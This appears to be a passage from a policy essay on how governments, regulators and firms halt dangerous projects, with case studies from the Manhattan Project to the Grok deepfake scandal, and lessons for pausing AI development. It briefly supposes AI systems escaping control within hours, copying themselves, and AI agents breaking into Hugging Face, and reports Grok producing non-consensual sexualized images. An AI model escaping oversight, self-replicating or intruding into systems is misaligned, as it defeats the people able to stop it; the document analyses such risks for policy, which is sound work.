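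Operation Warp Speed slowed down at the point where central control ended, which supporters of central authority could cite in their favor, but the states differed a great deal. Most relied on a federal arrangement with two big pharmacy chains to vaccinate nursing homes. West Virginia opted out, used local pharmacies that already served the homes, and finished giving first doses there around the end of December, ahead of the rest of the country. A national plan that paid the states earlier and let them choose their own methods might have done better than either tighter federal control or the actual hand-off to the states.

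The country also reached 20 million people with a first dose only about four weeks late, in late January. But GAO reported that companies had released only 63.7 million doses by the end of that month, against Warp Speed's original production goal of 300 million.

### Central money, several bets, private hands

The two projects were less centralized than their reputations suggest, and in similar ways.

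| | Manhattan Project | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|
| What the center controlled | Money, priority for materials, sites, deadlines | Money, priority for materials, choice of candidates |
| Technical bets | Several ways to make bomb material; two bomb designs | Six vaccines of three types |
| Who did the work | Industrial companies and universities | Drug companies and their suppliers |
| Useful work outside the program | British calculations; the Navy's thermal diffusion | Earlier vaccine research; Pfizer and BioNTech's development |
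| Time to first success | 34 months from Groves's appointment | 7 months from the announcement |
| Approximate cost | $2.2 billion at the time | $13 billion committed by the end of 2020 |

In both projects, the federal government removed competition for scarce resources and paid for failed attempts. Private companies would not normally build three kinds of uranium plant to see which worked best, but a government could afford to. This is a real advantage of central mobilization, but it has little to do with giving one office the power to settle every question.

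Successful projects are also the ones people remember. German scientists discovered fission in December 1938, and by the spring of 1940 a large part of a leading Berlin institute was working on uranium. Yet Germany was little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. Gosling attributes this partly to the government's failure to form a coherent strategy. Japan's effort lost its priority as materials ran short. Authoritarian government in wartime did not guarantee an effective program in either country. A defender of centralization could reply that Germany had too little central direction, since several rival organizations shared the work.

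Japan's Fifth Generation computer project is a clearer example. In 1982 the trade ministry began a ten-year program to build machines that could reason and understand ordinary language. It spent about $400 million and recruited engineers from leading electronics firms, so it had both central money and private expertise. But it relied mainly on one approach, specialized parallel computers running programs based on formal logic. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the specialized machines had little commercial use. A wider range of approaches might not have saved the project, because nobody in the 1980s had nearly enough computing power for its goals. Fast mobilization seems to work best when the basic science is ready and the main obstacles are money, materials and engineering.

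### Manhattan Projects for AI

In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and Aschenbrenner's proposal that year draws on similar wartime precedents. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

Federal officials have since compared the urgency and ambition of a much looser program, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project's. The mission began in November 2025 and joins 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and national laboratories to use AI in scientific research, according to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese report, says that the Energy Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications in July 2026, and that universities lead about 60% of them.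 Federal commitments exceed $5 billion. The program runs many projects in parallel, has no equivalent of Groves, and does not control the companies that build the leading AI systems.

A government might struggle to gain such control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a fully state-run project is very unlikely because of its cost, the legal obstacles and the government's lack of capacity. It points out that the Defense Production Act mainly makes companies fill government orders first, which is how Warp Speed used it. The paper favors a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, partly because more participants would mean more open debate about risks.

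Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, reads the same law more broadly. The government might use it to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a leading model, though she notes that lawyers dispute this. She proposes ways to make a central project safer if one exists, mostly by dividing power inside it, but does not say whether the government should centralize AI development.

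Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting one designated person. The staff member might then have to justify the halt within an hour, and keeping it in place would require approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt. Restarting would be harder, because the team would have to show a board of technical experts that it was safe to continue, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve the most consequential steps. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse the staff's power to halt runs. Staff could instead submit pause requests for a separate team to review quickly, but she warns that this might be too slow if a system could escape control within hours. She considers letting all staff pause a run immediately the most cautious policy.

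Her model for escalating warnings is CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. It did this by letting urgent messages overtake routine ones and reach all recipients at once, without giving anyone new power to act on the warnings.

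She sees the Manhattan Project partly as a warning. In 1945 its leaders set up an Interim Committee to advise on using the bomb and on postwar atomic policy. Four physicists advised the committee, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. She wants the technical experts on an AI board to have binding votes.

### From building fast to stopping fast

A government that can build a bomb or a vaccine in a crash program may still fail to stop a dangerous project. Building requires thousands of people to cooperate for months or years. Stopping may require only one order, but somebody has to learn of the danger and want to stop, and a successful crash program gives its leaders strong reasons to continue.

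Groves's organization was good at stopping work that slowed it down. It canceled the centrifuge less than two months after he arrived, and in July 1944 it gave up its design for a plutonium gun bomb soon after tests confirmed that the plutonium was unsuitable. These decisions helped the project reach its goal, but we can infer little from them about how it would have responded to evidence that the goal itself was wrong.

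The Manhattan Project's single command did not always hear about dangers in time, either, and in the autumn of 1942 it nearly missed the chance to decide on one. The physicist Arthur Compton had decided to attempt the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction under the stands of a Chicago sports field without telling Groves or the scientific committee above him. When they found out, they spent several days checking that the reaction would not run out of control in the middle of the city, and correctly concluded that the risk was small.

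The main reason for the project was fear of a German bomb. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from having one. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the work continued with Japan as the target. That July, Szilard and dozens of his colleagues signed a petition asking President Harry Truman not to use the bomb before offering Japan public terms of surrender. They sent it through official channels, but Groves, who ran the project, held it until August 1, and Truman probably never saw it. Whether or not Truman's decision was right, Groves controlled how quickly criticism of his own project reached the president.

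The US government's swine flu program of 1976 is closer to a false alarm about AI. In February a new flu virus killed a soldier at an army base in New Jersey. On March 24, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Vaccinations began on October 1, although nobody had found the virus spreading outside the base. More than 40 million people received the vaccine. In November a doctor in Minnesota reported a case of paralysis after vaccination. The government suspended the program about a month later, after other states had reported similar cases. The vaccine seems to have caused roughly one extra case of this paralysis per 100,000 people vaccinated. It was sensible to prepare doses in the spring, but officials could have stored them and waited. They found it hard to do less when no epidemic appeared because they had promised to vaccinate everyone.

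Operation Warp Speed had better ways to stop than the Manhattan Project, and people other than its leaders controlled most of them. AstraZeneca paused its trials in September 2020 after a volunteer fell ill, and Janssen paused its own in October. Neither company needed permission from Warp Speed's leaders. That autumn the FDA also insisted on about two months of safety data before authorizing a vaccine, despite objections from the White House. In April 2021, federal health agencies recommended pausing use of Janssen's vaccine after six reports of a rare type of blood clot among nearly 7 million people. Most states stopped giving it within a day, and the agencies lifted the pause ten days later. Some doctors thought the pause did more harm than good by making people afraid of vaccines, so here too, the ability to stop quickly can lead to unnecessary stops.

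The best argument that centralizing AI development would make it easier to stop is that the government would have fewer developers to coordinate. Barnett and Scher suggest that this would simplify a halt if a national project had absorbed all American AI development. They add that the project could switch to designing the technology needed to enforce the halt. But they also expect such a project to alarm other countries, which might start or speed up their own projects. That would make a halt harder to achieve outside the United States.

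There is some historical support for the domestic half of this argument. The US government owned its biological weapons program, so President Richard Nixon did not have to negotiate with companies to end it. He ended it by announcement in November 1969, after a review of about six months, and the military destroyed its stockpiles over the next few years. In 1975, however, Senate investigators revealed that the CIA had kept a small supply of shellfish toxin in a Washington laboratory, against the president's orders.

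## The Silicon Valley Bank run of March 2023

In March 2023, American officials had one weekend to stop a banking panic from spreading, whereas President Nixon could spend six months reviewing biological weapons because nothing forced him to hurry. The officials' response to the panic is probably the best evidence in favor of central authority in a crisis that unfolds within hours.

A bank lends or invests most of the money its customers deposit, so it cannot repay them all at once. If enough customers fear that it will run out of cash, each has a reason to withdraw before the others. This rush is called a *bank run*, and it can destroy a bank that might otherwise have survived.

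Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), in Santa Clara, California, mainly served technology start-ups and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. The government insures deposits only up to $250,000, and about 88% of SVB's deposits were uninsured when the bank failed, according to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025).

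### Four days in March

On Wednesday, March 8, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and planned to raise new capital. SVB meant these steps to strengthen the bank, but depositors took them as a sign of distress, as the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr told Congress in *Bank Oversight* (2023).

Customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits, within eight hours on Thursday, according to California's bank regulator, the DFPI (2023). SVB ended the day with a negative cash balance of about $958 million, and its managers expected customers to withdraw over $100 billion more on Friday. Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days before it failed in 2008, so SVB lost deposits about 35 times as fast per day.

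The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can lend to a troubled bank that hands over bonds or other assets as security. SVB did not test this arrangement in 2022. DFPI's *Order Taking Possession of Property and Business* (2023) records that SVB tried, with regulators' help, to transfer assets from several places but could not meet its obligations. The Federal Reserve later concluded that better preparation would probably not have saved SVB, though it might have made the failure more orderly.

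California closed SVB on Friday, March 10, and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks. On Sunday, March 12, New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which had also suffered a run. That evening, federal officials guaranteed every deposit at both banks and announced a new Federal Reserve lending program. Depositors could use all their money on Monday morning, as Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) had promised.

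The run also shows that quick, independent action can itself be dangerous, which the simple model of five independent bodies left out. SVB's depositors needed nobody's permission to act, and they responded to the bad news within a day, but each withdrawal left the bank weaker for everyone else.

### How three bodies agreed in a weekend

The law normally barred the FDIC from guaranteeing every deposit at a failed bank. Since 1991, the FDIC has had to handle bank failures in whatever way costs its insurance fund least, which often means uninsured depositors lose money. The *systemic-risk exception* lets it spend more when following this rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the exception in writing. The Treasury Secretary then decides after consulting the president.

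The guarantee was a case of required consent, since either board or the secretary could have blocked it. In the simple model, five bodies needed about 22.8 days to agree. In March 2023, the process took roughly two days, and both boards voted unanimously.

Unlike the bodies in that model, these three worked together to meet the same deadline, the reopening of banks and markets. Staff at the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and a third regulator shared live figures on withdrawals from the banks they supervised. FDIC lawyers sent their draft case to the Treasury and other agencies before the vote, so officials could settle objections early. Nobody had to create an agency, find an expert or ask Congress for money.

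The lending program, which relied on a separate emergency power, let banks borrow for up to a year against government bonds at their face value, even if the bonds would have sold for less. So a bank could raise cash without taking the kind of loss that had frightened SVB's customers. The Treasury approved the program and pledged $25 billion to protect the Federal Reserve against losses. By April 19, banks owed the program about $74 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation*.

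Private institutions would have struggled to do the same. On March 16, eleven large banks deposited $30 billion in First Republic, another bank that was losing customers, but even that much money did not restore confidence. The government's new lending program did not save First Republic either, and regulators had to close it on May 1.

Supporters of central authority can fairly cite this case, since only a national government could have made a believable promise that large. But the law divided the decision among three bodies, and the division caused little delay because they had agreed on a procedure long before.

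### Was the rescue necessary?

Martin Gruenberg, the FDIC's chairman, defended the guarantee at a Senate hearing. "There would have been a contagion," he said, according to Axios' *Key takeaways from first major Silicon Valley Bank collapse hearing* (2023). Officials had some evidence for this, since several other banks with large uninsured deposits were already struggling to meet withdrawals on March 10.

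The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) sets out the opposing view that two mid-sized banks posed little risk to the economy by themselves, that other banks might have survived the withdrawals, and that officials with broad powers may have "itchy trigger fingers". If that view is right, the guarantee would resemble a false halt.

GAO found that withdrawals from smaller banks slowed within a week and concluded that the guarantee probably helped. But it could not tell what would have happened without it, or separate its effect from that of the lending program announced the same day. Market indicators were also mixed. The cost of insuring against default by regional banks kept rising until the end of March, while expected swings in share prices rose less than they had several times in 2022.

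The FDIC expects the guarantee to cost its fund $16.7 billion, which it is recovering from 110 banks. The guarantee moved these losses from the failed banks' customers to other banks. The more lasting harm may be *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will cover the losses. Large depositors now have less reason to check whether their bank is sound. However, SVB's shareholders lost their investments and its senior managers lost their jobs.

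Officials had also stretched the systemic-risk exception before. They invoked it five times in 2008 and 2009, never for a bank the FDIC had already taken over, and used it to justify two programs open to healthy banks. Congress narrowed the exception in 2010, but officials could still use it in 2023, which suggests that a legislature can narrow an emergency power without making it useless.

The law relies on review after the fact to discourage misuse. The Treasury Secretary must record the reasons for the decision and notify Congress within three days, and GAO must examine the decision. A recent law also requires the failed bank's regulator to report on its own supervision of the bank.

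### Sixteen months of warnings

The Federal Reserve helped organize a rescue in two days, but before that it had failed for well over a year to make SVB fix its problems. Its own review, published in April 2023, describes the following steps. A *finding* is a formal notice that a bank must correct a weakness.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings on how SVB manages its cash, but leave its rating satisfactory |
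| May 2022 | They issue three more, on its board and risk management |
| July 2022 | SVB starts failing its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals |
| August 2022 | Supervisors downgrade SVB for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | They issue a finding on its exposure to interest rates |
| February 2023 | Staff tell the Federal Reserve's board that SVB has "significant safety and soundness risks" |
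| March 10, 2023 | SVB fails with 31 findings open, about three times as many as similar banks |

Supervisors had also spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required SVB to address many of these weaknesses, but the bank failed before they delivered it. The four days from SVB's announcement to the guarantee were less than 1% of the time since the November 2021 findings. A faster rescue would have saved little compared with demanding fixes earlier and more firmly, although SVB's managers might not have complied in time.

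The Federal Reserve had the power to downgrade SVB, restrict its growth and take enforcement action, so lack of power does not explain the delay. SVB's supervisors worked at the Fed's regional bank in San Francisco and usually sought agreement from staff in Washington before changing a rating. Enforcement against a bank of SVB's size required Washington's approval. Although the Fed looked like a central authority from outside, its decisions depended on consent from more than one office, with no deadline for reaching agreement.

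Supervisors kept waiting for more evidence. In November 2021 they hesitated to lower SVB's rating because they had rated the bank satisfactory only that July. Earlier that year, staff had told SVB to expect an enforcement agreement about its computer systems, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

Supervisors had clear numbers but explained them away. SVB failed its own cash tests, which broke a regulation and should have led supervisors to demand immediate action, but they accepted that the shortfall was merely "operational". The bank also switched to gentler assumptions, which hid some of the risk. Under the stricter rules that the Federal Reserve had relaxed in 2019, SVB would have shown a 9% shortfall in easily sold assets by December 2022.

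The economist Paul Kupiec told the Senate that SVB's precarious condition was "obvious" from the reports the bank filed with regulators (Kupiec, 2023). That is easier to say after a failure, and outsiders who noticed could do little except warn others or withdraw their money.

Starling, a consulting firm, also blames slow decisions in a newer review. Michelle Bowman, who now leads the Federal Reserve's bank supervision, summarized the review's first findings in September 2026. She said supervisors "knew, or should have known" of SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026). Examiners believed doing nothing was safer for them personally than acting wrongly, and were unsure who had the authority to decide.

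Both reviews have weaknesses. Federal Reserve staff wrote the first quickly and about their own institution. That review partly blamed the looser rules of 2019, whereas Bowman says deregulation did not cause the supervisors' delays. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) points out that Bowman voted for those rules and questions Starling's ties to Randal Quarles, their architect. The Federal Reserve has not released Starling's full report. Both reviews nonetheless agree that supervisors were too slow to act and that unclear authority contributed, so that is the safest conclusion to draw.

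Examiners must now send supervision leaders a monthly report on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. This should help uncertain warnings reach someone senior. But Bowman has also moved to shrink the supervision division by about 30%, which could leave fewer people to notice problems.

### What an AI authority has and lacks

The weekend rescue depended on several advantages that took decades to build, and a US authority responsible for AI emergencies would start with few of them.

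| Advantage | Banking in March 2023 | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | The FDIC protects depositors and winds up failed banks | A new task force coordinates federal AI work in general |
| Authority granted in advance | The systemic-risk exception and emergency lending | Export controls and courts, but no general shutdown law |
| Money at hand | An insurance fund, central bank loans and Treasury backing | No dedicated emergency fund |
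| Measurable trigger | A bank cannot pay what it owes | No agreed measure of danger |
| Live information | Regulators can get figures from banks within hours | Mostly what companies choose to share |
| Practice | The FDIC had closed more than 500 banks since 2008 | Very little, apart from the June order to Anthropic |

Legislation could provide some of these fairly soon. The AI Kill Switch Act would grant authority in advance, and the draft SAFE AI Act would improve information. The European Union's AI Office already has a defined mandate, but its first inquiry has taken months.

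A trigger is harder to define for an AI system than for a bank. Nobody disputed that SVB had run out of cash, but engineers could argue for days about whether an AI system was pursuing a goal of its own. Automatic shutdown rules for tests avoid some of this argument by relying on simpler events. SVB's treatment of its cash tests is a warning for AI developers, who also design and run many of their own safety tests. A trigger would be more reliable if someone outside the company took the measurement and staff could not excuse a bad result.

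Shutting down an AI system imposes losses on its developer and customers. A compensation fund could make companies less likely to resist a shutdown order and officials less afraid of issuing one by mistake. It could also create moral hazard if developers expected the government to pay for their carelessness, so it might cover only customers.

Even with all these advantages, an AI authority might not respond as fast as the government did in March 2023. A bank run depends on what people believe, so a credible promise can end it before the government has paid out much money, but a promise would not stop an AI agent that was copying itself.

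The weekend also gave officials about two days to agree while little money could leave, because most large transfers had to wait until the payment system reopened. By contrast, the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did much of their work on a Saturday and Sunday.

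## Many regulators, one product: the Boeing 737 MAX and Grok

The bank rescue of March 2023 required three American bodies to agree, but when a product is sold around the world, dozens of national regulators can often each halt it at home without asking the others. In 2019, regulators acting separately grounded the Boeing 737 MAX airliner within four days of its second crash, although the American agency that knew most about the jet was among the last to act. In early 2026, governments tried to stop the chatbot Grok from making sexualized images of real people, but many of them did not have enough power over it.

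### A forecast of 15 more crashes

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. The jet had new software called MCAS that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on this flight that sensor was faulty. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manual with the approval of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

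About a week later, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle this kind of nose-down movement. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), officials mentioned MCAS in a draft of the directive but deleted the reference. Under pressure from customers, Boeing described the software to airlines three days after the directive.

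On December 3, FAA staff estimated that if nobody fixed MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, about one every two years, with over 2,900 deaths. A review board saw the estimate on December 11. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and let the jet keep flying in the meantime. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more jets between the first crash and the second.

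This decision was less reckless than it sounds, judging by the FAA's own figures. The FAA based its estimate on a future fleet of 4,800 jets, but only a few hundred were flying. If the risk was proportional to the number in service, the chance of another crash before July was roughly 2%.

The weak point was an assumption that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. Two crews faced the fault on the same Lion Air jet. The first recovered with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. The second crashed the next day. Boeing knew that one of its own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator, long enough to lose a real aircraft. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

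### Boeing's role in its own oversight

Under *delegated certification*, the FAA authorizes some of a manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf that a design meets the rules. The company's engineers know the aircraft best, and the FAA could hardly hire enough people to check every part. But these employees depend on the company for their pay and promotion. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw the work of roughly 1,500 of them.

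The House committee concluded that the crashes resulted partly from *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator's decisions favor the industry it oversees. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) highlights the finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, had worked from 2013 to 2017 for a trade group that represents Boeing and other aerospace companies. He returned to the FAA only after it had certified the MAX. In February 2019, he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". He later told investigators that he did not know the details of the December estimate.

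Some evidence in the committee's report, which Democratic staff wrote, suggests that the FAA was uninformed as much as captured. Boeing had described MCAS in fragments to separate groups within the FAA, so few officials could see how dangerous it was. An FAA review after the first crash found that Boeing had broken no rules, which suggests that the rules were inadequate.

Capture at the FAA also doesn't fully explain why other countries let the jet keep flying. Any country could have grounded the MAX in the 132 days after the Lion Air crash, but other regulators relied heavily on the FAA's judgment and had not seen its estimate. Their independence therefore saved little time, as in the simple model when every regulator waits for the same warning.

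### Four days in March 2019

On Sunday, March 10, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. MCAS had again reacted to a faulty sensor.

| Date | Who stopped the jet | The FAA's position |
|---|---|---|
| March 10 | Ethiopian Airlines, for its own fleet | None yet |
| March 11 | China and Indonesia; Cayman Airways, voluntarily | It has no data on which to act |
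| March 12 | Authorities in Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, Britain, France, Germany and Ireland, then the European Union's aviation agency | Its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft" |
| March 13 | Canada, then the United States | It grounds the jet at 3:00 p.m. |

Fortune (2019) described a "global standoff" as American regulators kept supporting the jet after Europe had banned it. The standoff ended because of new evidence. On the morning of March 13, Boeing called Bahrami and showed him how closely the paths of the two flights that crashed matched. Boeing's investigator in Ethiopia had also found a part showing that the wing flaps were retracted, as they must be for MCAS to operate. Bahrami then told the acting administrator to ground the fleet.

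The FAA could therefore act within hours once its officials were convinced, but part of the evidence that convinced them came from Boeing, the company they were supposed to oversee. Boeing recommended suspending flights worldwide that day (Crisis24, 2019), but said it still had "full confidence" in the jet's safety (Flightradar24, *Airlines and regulators ground 737 MAX in wake of Ethiopian Airlines crash*, 2019).

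US airlines operated only 74 of the 387 jets in service, so other authorities had probably grounded most of the fleet before the FAA acted. Acting sooner than the FAA was valuable, but the earlier delay mattered much more. If crashes had continued at a rate of one every 132 days, the chance of another crash in the nearly three days between the Chinese and US orders would have been about 2%. Grounding the jets at any time in the four months before the second crash would have saved 157 lives.

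### Why China went first

China, a highly centralized state, was the first to ground the MAX by government order. Fortune's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019) reported the order on March 11, the day after the crash. The order covered nearly 100 jets, about a quarter of the world's MAX fleet. Supporters of central authority can fairly count this as a fast and correct decision.

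China may have had motives besides safety. It was in a trade war with the United States, and a Chinese state-owned company was developing a competing airliner. South China Morning Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge* interpreted the order as a sign that the FAA no longer had unrivaled authority over aviation safety. But PaxEx.Aero (2019) considered it "highly unlikely" that politics played a part. The order disrupted China's own airlines, and countries with no obvious quarrel with Boeing, such as Singapore and Australia, did the same a day later. Safety was probably reason enough, even if some officials welcomed the chance to embarrass Washington.

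The decision was also politically easy for China's leaders, since most of the blame would fall on an American company and its regulator. In Wuhan nine months later, a warning would have embarrassed the local officials who had to issue it, and they delayed. Central command may work quickly when the bad news is about someone else. A fast response did not require central command in this case, because Ethiopian Airlines and tiny Cayman Airways grounded their own MAX jets at about the same time.

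Politics may have played a larger part in the jet's return. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. Canadian and European regulators no longer trusted the FAA's review enough to rely on it, so they did their own and took about two months longer. The extra work had some benefit, since they approved a way for pilots to silence a distracting false alarm, which the FAA had not done. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights on the jet until January 2023, 26 months after the FAA's decision. The pandemic had reduced demand for flights, but China's relations with the United States were also poor.

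### Grok's images and the first responses

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. People had been using it to undress women in photographs since at least May 2025. In late December, requests to show real women and girls in bikinis or transparent clothing became a trend on X, and Grok posted the results publicly. Bloomberg reported an estimate of about 6,700 sexualized images an hour on January 5 and 6.

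The table counts days from January 1, 2026, around the time the trend became widely known. Counting from the first reported cases would add nearly eight months to every figure.

| Authority | First action | Days | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Ministers report the images to prosecutors, January 2 | 1 | Police searched X's Paris offices on February 3 |
| United Kingdom | The media regulator, Ofcom, contacts X, January 5 | 4 | Formal investigation from January 12, still open in October |
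| European Commission | Orders X to keep its Grok documents, January 8 | 7 | Formal investigation announced on January 26 |
| Japan | Officials summon X's local subsidiary, January 9 | 8 | No reply from X a week later |
| Indonesia | Blocks Grok, January 10 | 9 | Access restored on February 1 |
| Malaysia | Blocks Grok, January 11 | 10 | Access restored on January 23, after X added safeguards |
| California | Attorney general opens an investigation, January 14 | 13 | Joined 34 other states in demanding changes on January 23 |
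| Philippines | Blocks Grok, January 16 | 15 | Access restored on January 21, after xAI promised changes |

Malaysia and Indonesia were the first countries to block Grok, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). Storyboard18's *Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok over surge in non-consensual AI-generated sexual imagery* reports that India had already ordered X to stop Grok from generating obscene content. The Commission's document order protected evidence but did not stop any images. It extended an order from the previous year and ran to the end of 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualized AI deepfakes* (2026).

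On January 9, X limited Grok's public image replies to paying subscribers, though other users could still edit pictures elsewhere on X and in the Grok app. On January 14, it announced that Grok would no longer show real people in revealing clothing on X. By then two countries had blocked the chatbot, Ofcom was investigating, and Britain's prime minister had raised the possibility of banning X. The combined pressure probably influenced the company, but the dates do not show which authority's actions led to the change.

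Ofcom called the new restrictions a "welcome development" but continued its investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. Its caution was justified, since Reuters reported that Grok was still making sexualized images on request, even when users said the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

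This finding also raises doubts about the quick blocks. They were the strongest early measures, but they stopped harmless uses of Grok along with harmful ones, and many people can get around a national block. A regulator that can halt a product in a day also needs a reliable way to decide when it is safe to restart. All three governments restored access within about three weeks, two of them after accepting the company's assurances.

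### Ofcom's nine months

Ofcom asked X for an explanation on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to respond, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. It opened a formal investigation on January 12. By October 14, nine months later, it had only just begun deciding whether X had broken the law. X did tighten its age checks for pornography during the investigation, after Ofcom found that some unverified users could still see it.

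Much of the delay is procedural. Ofcom must let a company respond to the case, issue a provisional decision and consider the company's answer before making a final one. To block a service, it must ask a court. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X* quotes the law professor Lorna Woods as saying Ofcom could do so immediately only in "rare circumstances".

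Griffiths, Ofcom's director of online safety, conceded in a letter to a parliamentary committee that this route does not allow "particularly speedy action" (*Online Safety Act*, 2026). Even a temporary court order requires about as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom impose interim measures itself in urgent cases. He also reported that Ofcom had fined 11 companies a total of more than £7 million through 31 fines, but that only two had paid, a total of £135,000. Most of the 11 were small overseas services, and he expected larger firms to be more likely to pay.

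Some of this slowness protects free expression. Millions of people discuss politics on X, and a ministry that can block it on its own could also use that power against its critics. Foreign pressure may also discourage regulators. When the prime minister raised a possible ban, a member of the US Congress threatened sanctions against Britain. A temporary power to suspend one image feature, with a judge reviewing the suspension within days, would have threatened speech much less than blocking all of X.

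### When a second regulator helps

Overlapping jurisdiction worked for the MAX because every country controls its own airspace, so regulators in Europe and Asia could ground the jet there while the FAA hesitated. Governments had less control over Grok because they could block access at home, but only the company could change the chatbot. Japan lacked even that power because its AI law contains no penalties. Adding regulators protects people only if each one can stop the product or impose a penalty its maker cannot ignore.

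Having many regulators leads to more false halts, as in the simple model of five bodies, but a mistaken grounding by one country stops flights only there, unless others copy it. By the evening of March 12, the FAA could correctly say that no other authority had given it data to justify a grounding. The other authorities were mostly reacting to the same public fact, that two new jets of the same model had crashed soon after takeoff, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Even if they had all been wrong, a few days of canceled flights would have been a modest sacrifice to guard against a third crash.

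Duplicate inquiries also take extra money and time. X faced separate inquiries into Grok from two British regulators, the European Commission, Ireland's data protection authority, French prosecutors and California. These authorities enforce different laws but need much of the same evidence. Sharing it would save work without giving any one of them a veto over the others.

### A model used only inside its developer

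If an AI company uses a dangerous model only for its own research, regulators abroad cannot restrict it as they did the 737 MAX and Grok, because the model is not in use in their countries.

The law may not cover a model with no outside users either. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that Britain's online safety law does not cover even a public chatbot if it lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. A model used only internally seems even less likely to be covered. Lawyers also dispute whether the European Union's rules apply to internal tests.

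The developer's home country would then be in the FAA's position between the two crashes, but with no foreign regulator able to step in directly. If its main AI agency was captured or hesitant, the best substitute would be a second domestic body with its own access to the company and its own power to order a pause. Foreign governments would have to use indirect pressure, such as restricting the developer's other products or its supply of chips. A large market like the European Union could credibly threaten this, but a small country probably could not.

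Regulators would also have to know about the danger. Regulators abroad learned about the MAX from public crashes, whereas a problem with an internal model might stay hidden until the model attacked someone outside the company, as happened to Hugging Face. Governments could agree to share serious risk estimates immediately. If the FAA had shared its estimate in December 2018, another regulator might have grounded the MAX before the second crash. But such an agreement would be harder to reach for AI, because a warning about a leading model could also reveal its capabilities to a rival.

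## Firms under sudden shock: Toyota, Nokia, Ericsson and the Great Recession

Companies are easier to compare than governments because two companies may make the same product and lose the same supplier on the same day. Their accounts also show roughly how much a slow response cost.

### The valve that stopped Toyota

At 4:18 a.m. on Saturday, February 1, 1997, a fire broke out in a factory in Kariya, Japan, owned by the car-parts maker Aisin Seiki. By 9 a.m. it had destroyed almost all the equipment for making proportioning valves, small parts that control the pressure on a car's rear brakes. Nearly every Toyota needed one, and Aisin was Toyota's only supplier. The factory made 32,500 valves a day for Toyota and other carmakers. Toyota used *just-in-time* production, in which parts arrive shortly before workers need them, so only two or three days' worth were in stock.

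*Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1997) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with managers at six of the companies involved. Aisin set up an emergency office at 5:30 a.m., while the valve lines were still burning. Since it could not rebuild them quickly, it asked other firms to make the valves and began faxing them its drawings on Sunday. Sixty-two firms responded. Eventually about 70 made valves, and roughly 150 more helped indirectly, for example by finding machines and drills. Few of them had made such valves before, and one, the sewing-machine maker Brother Industries, had never made a car part.

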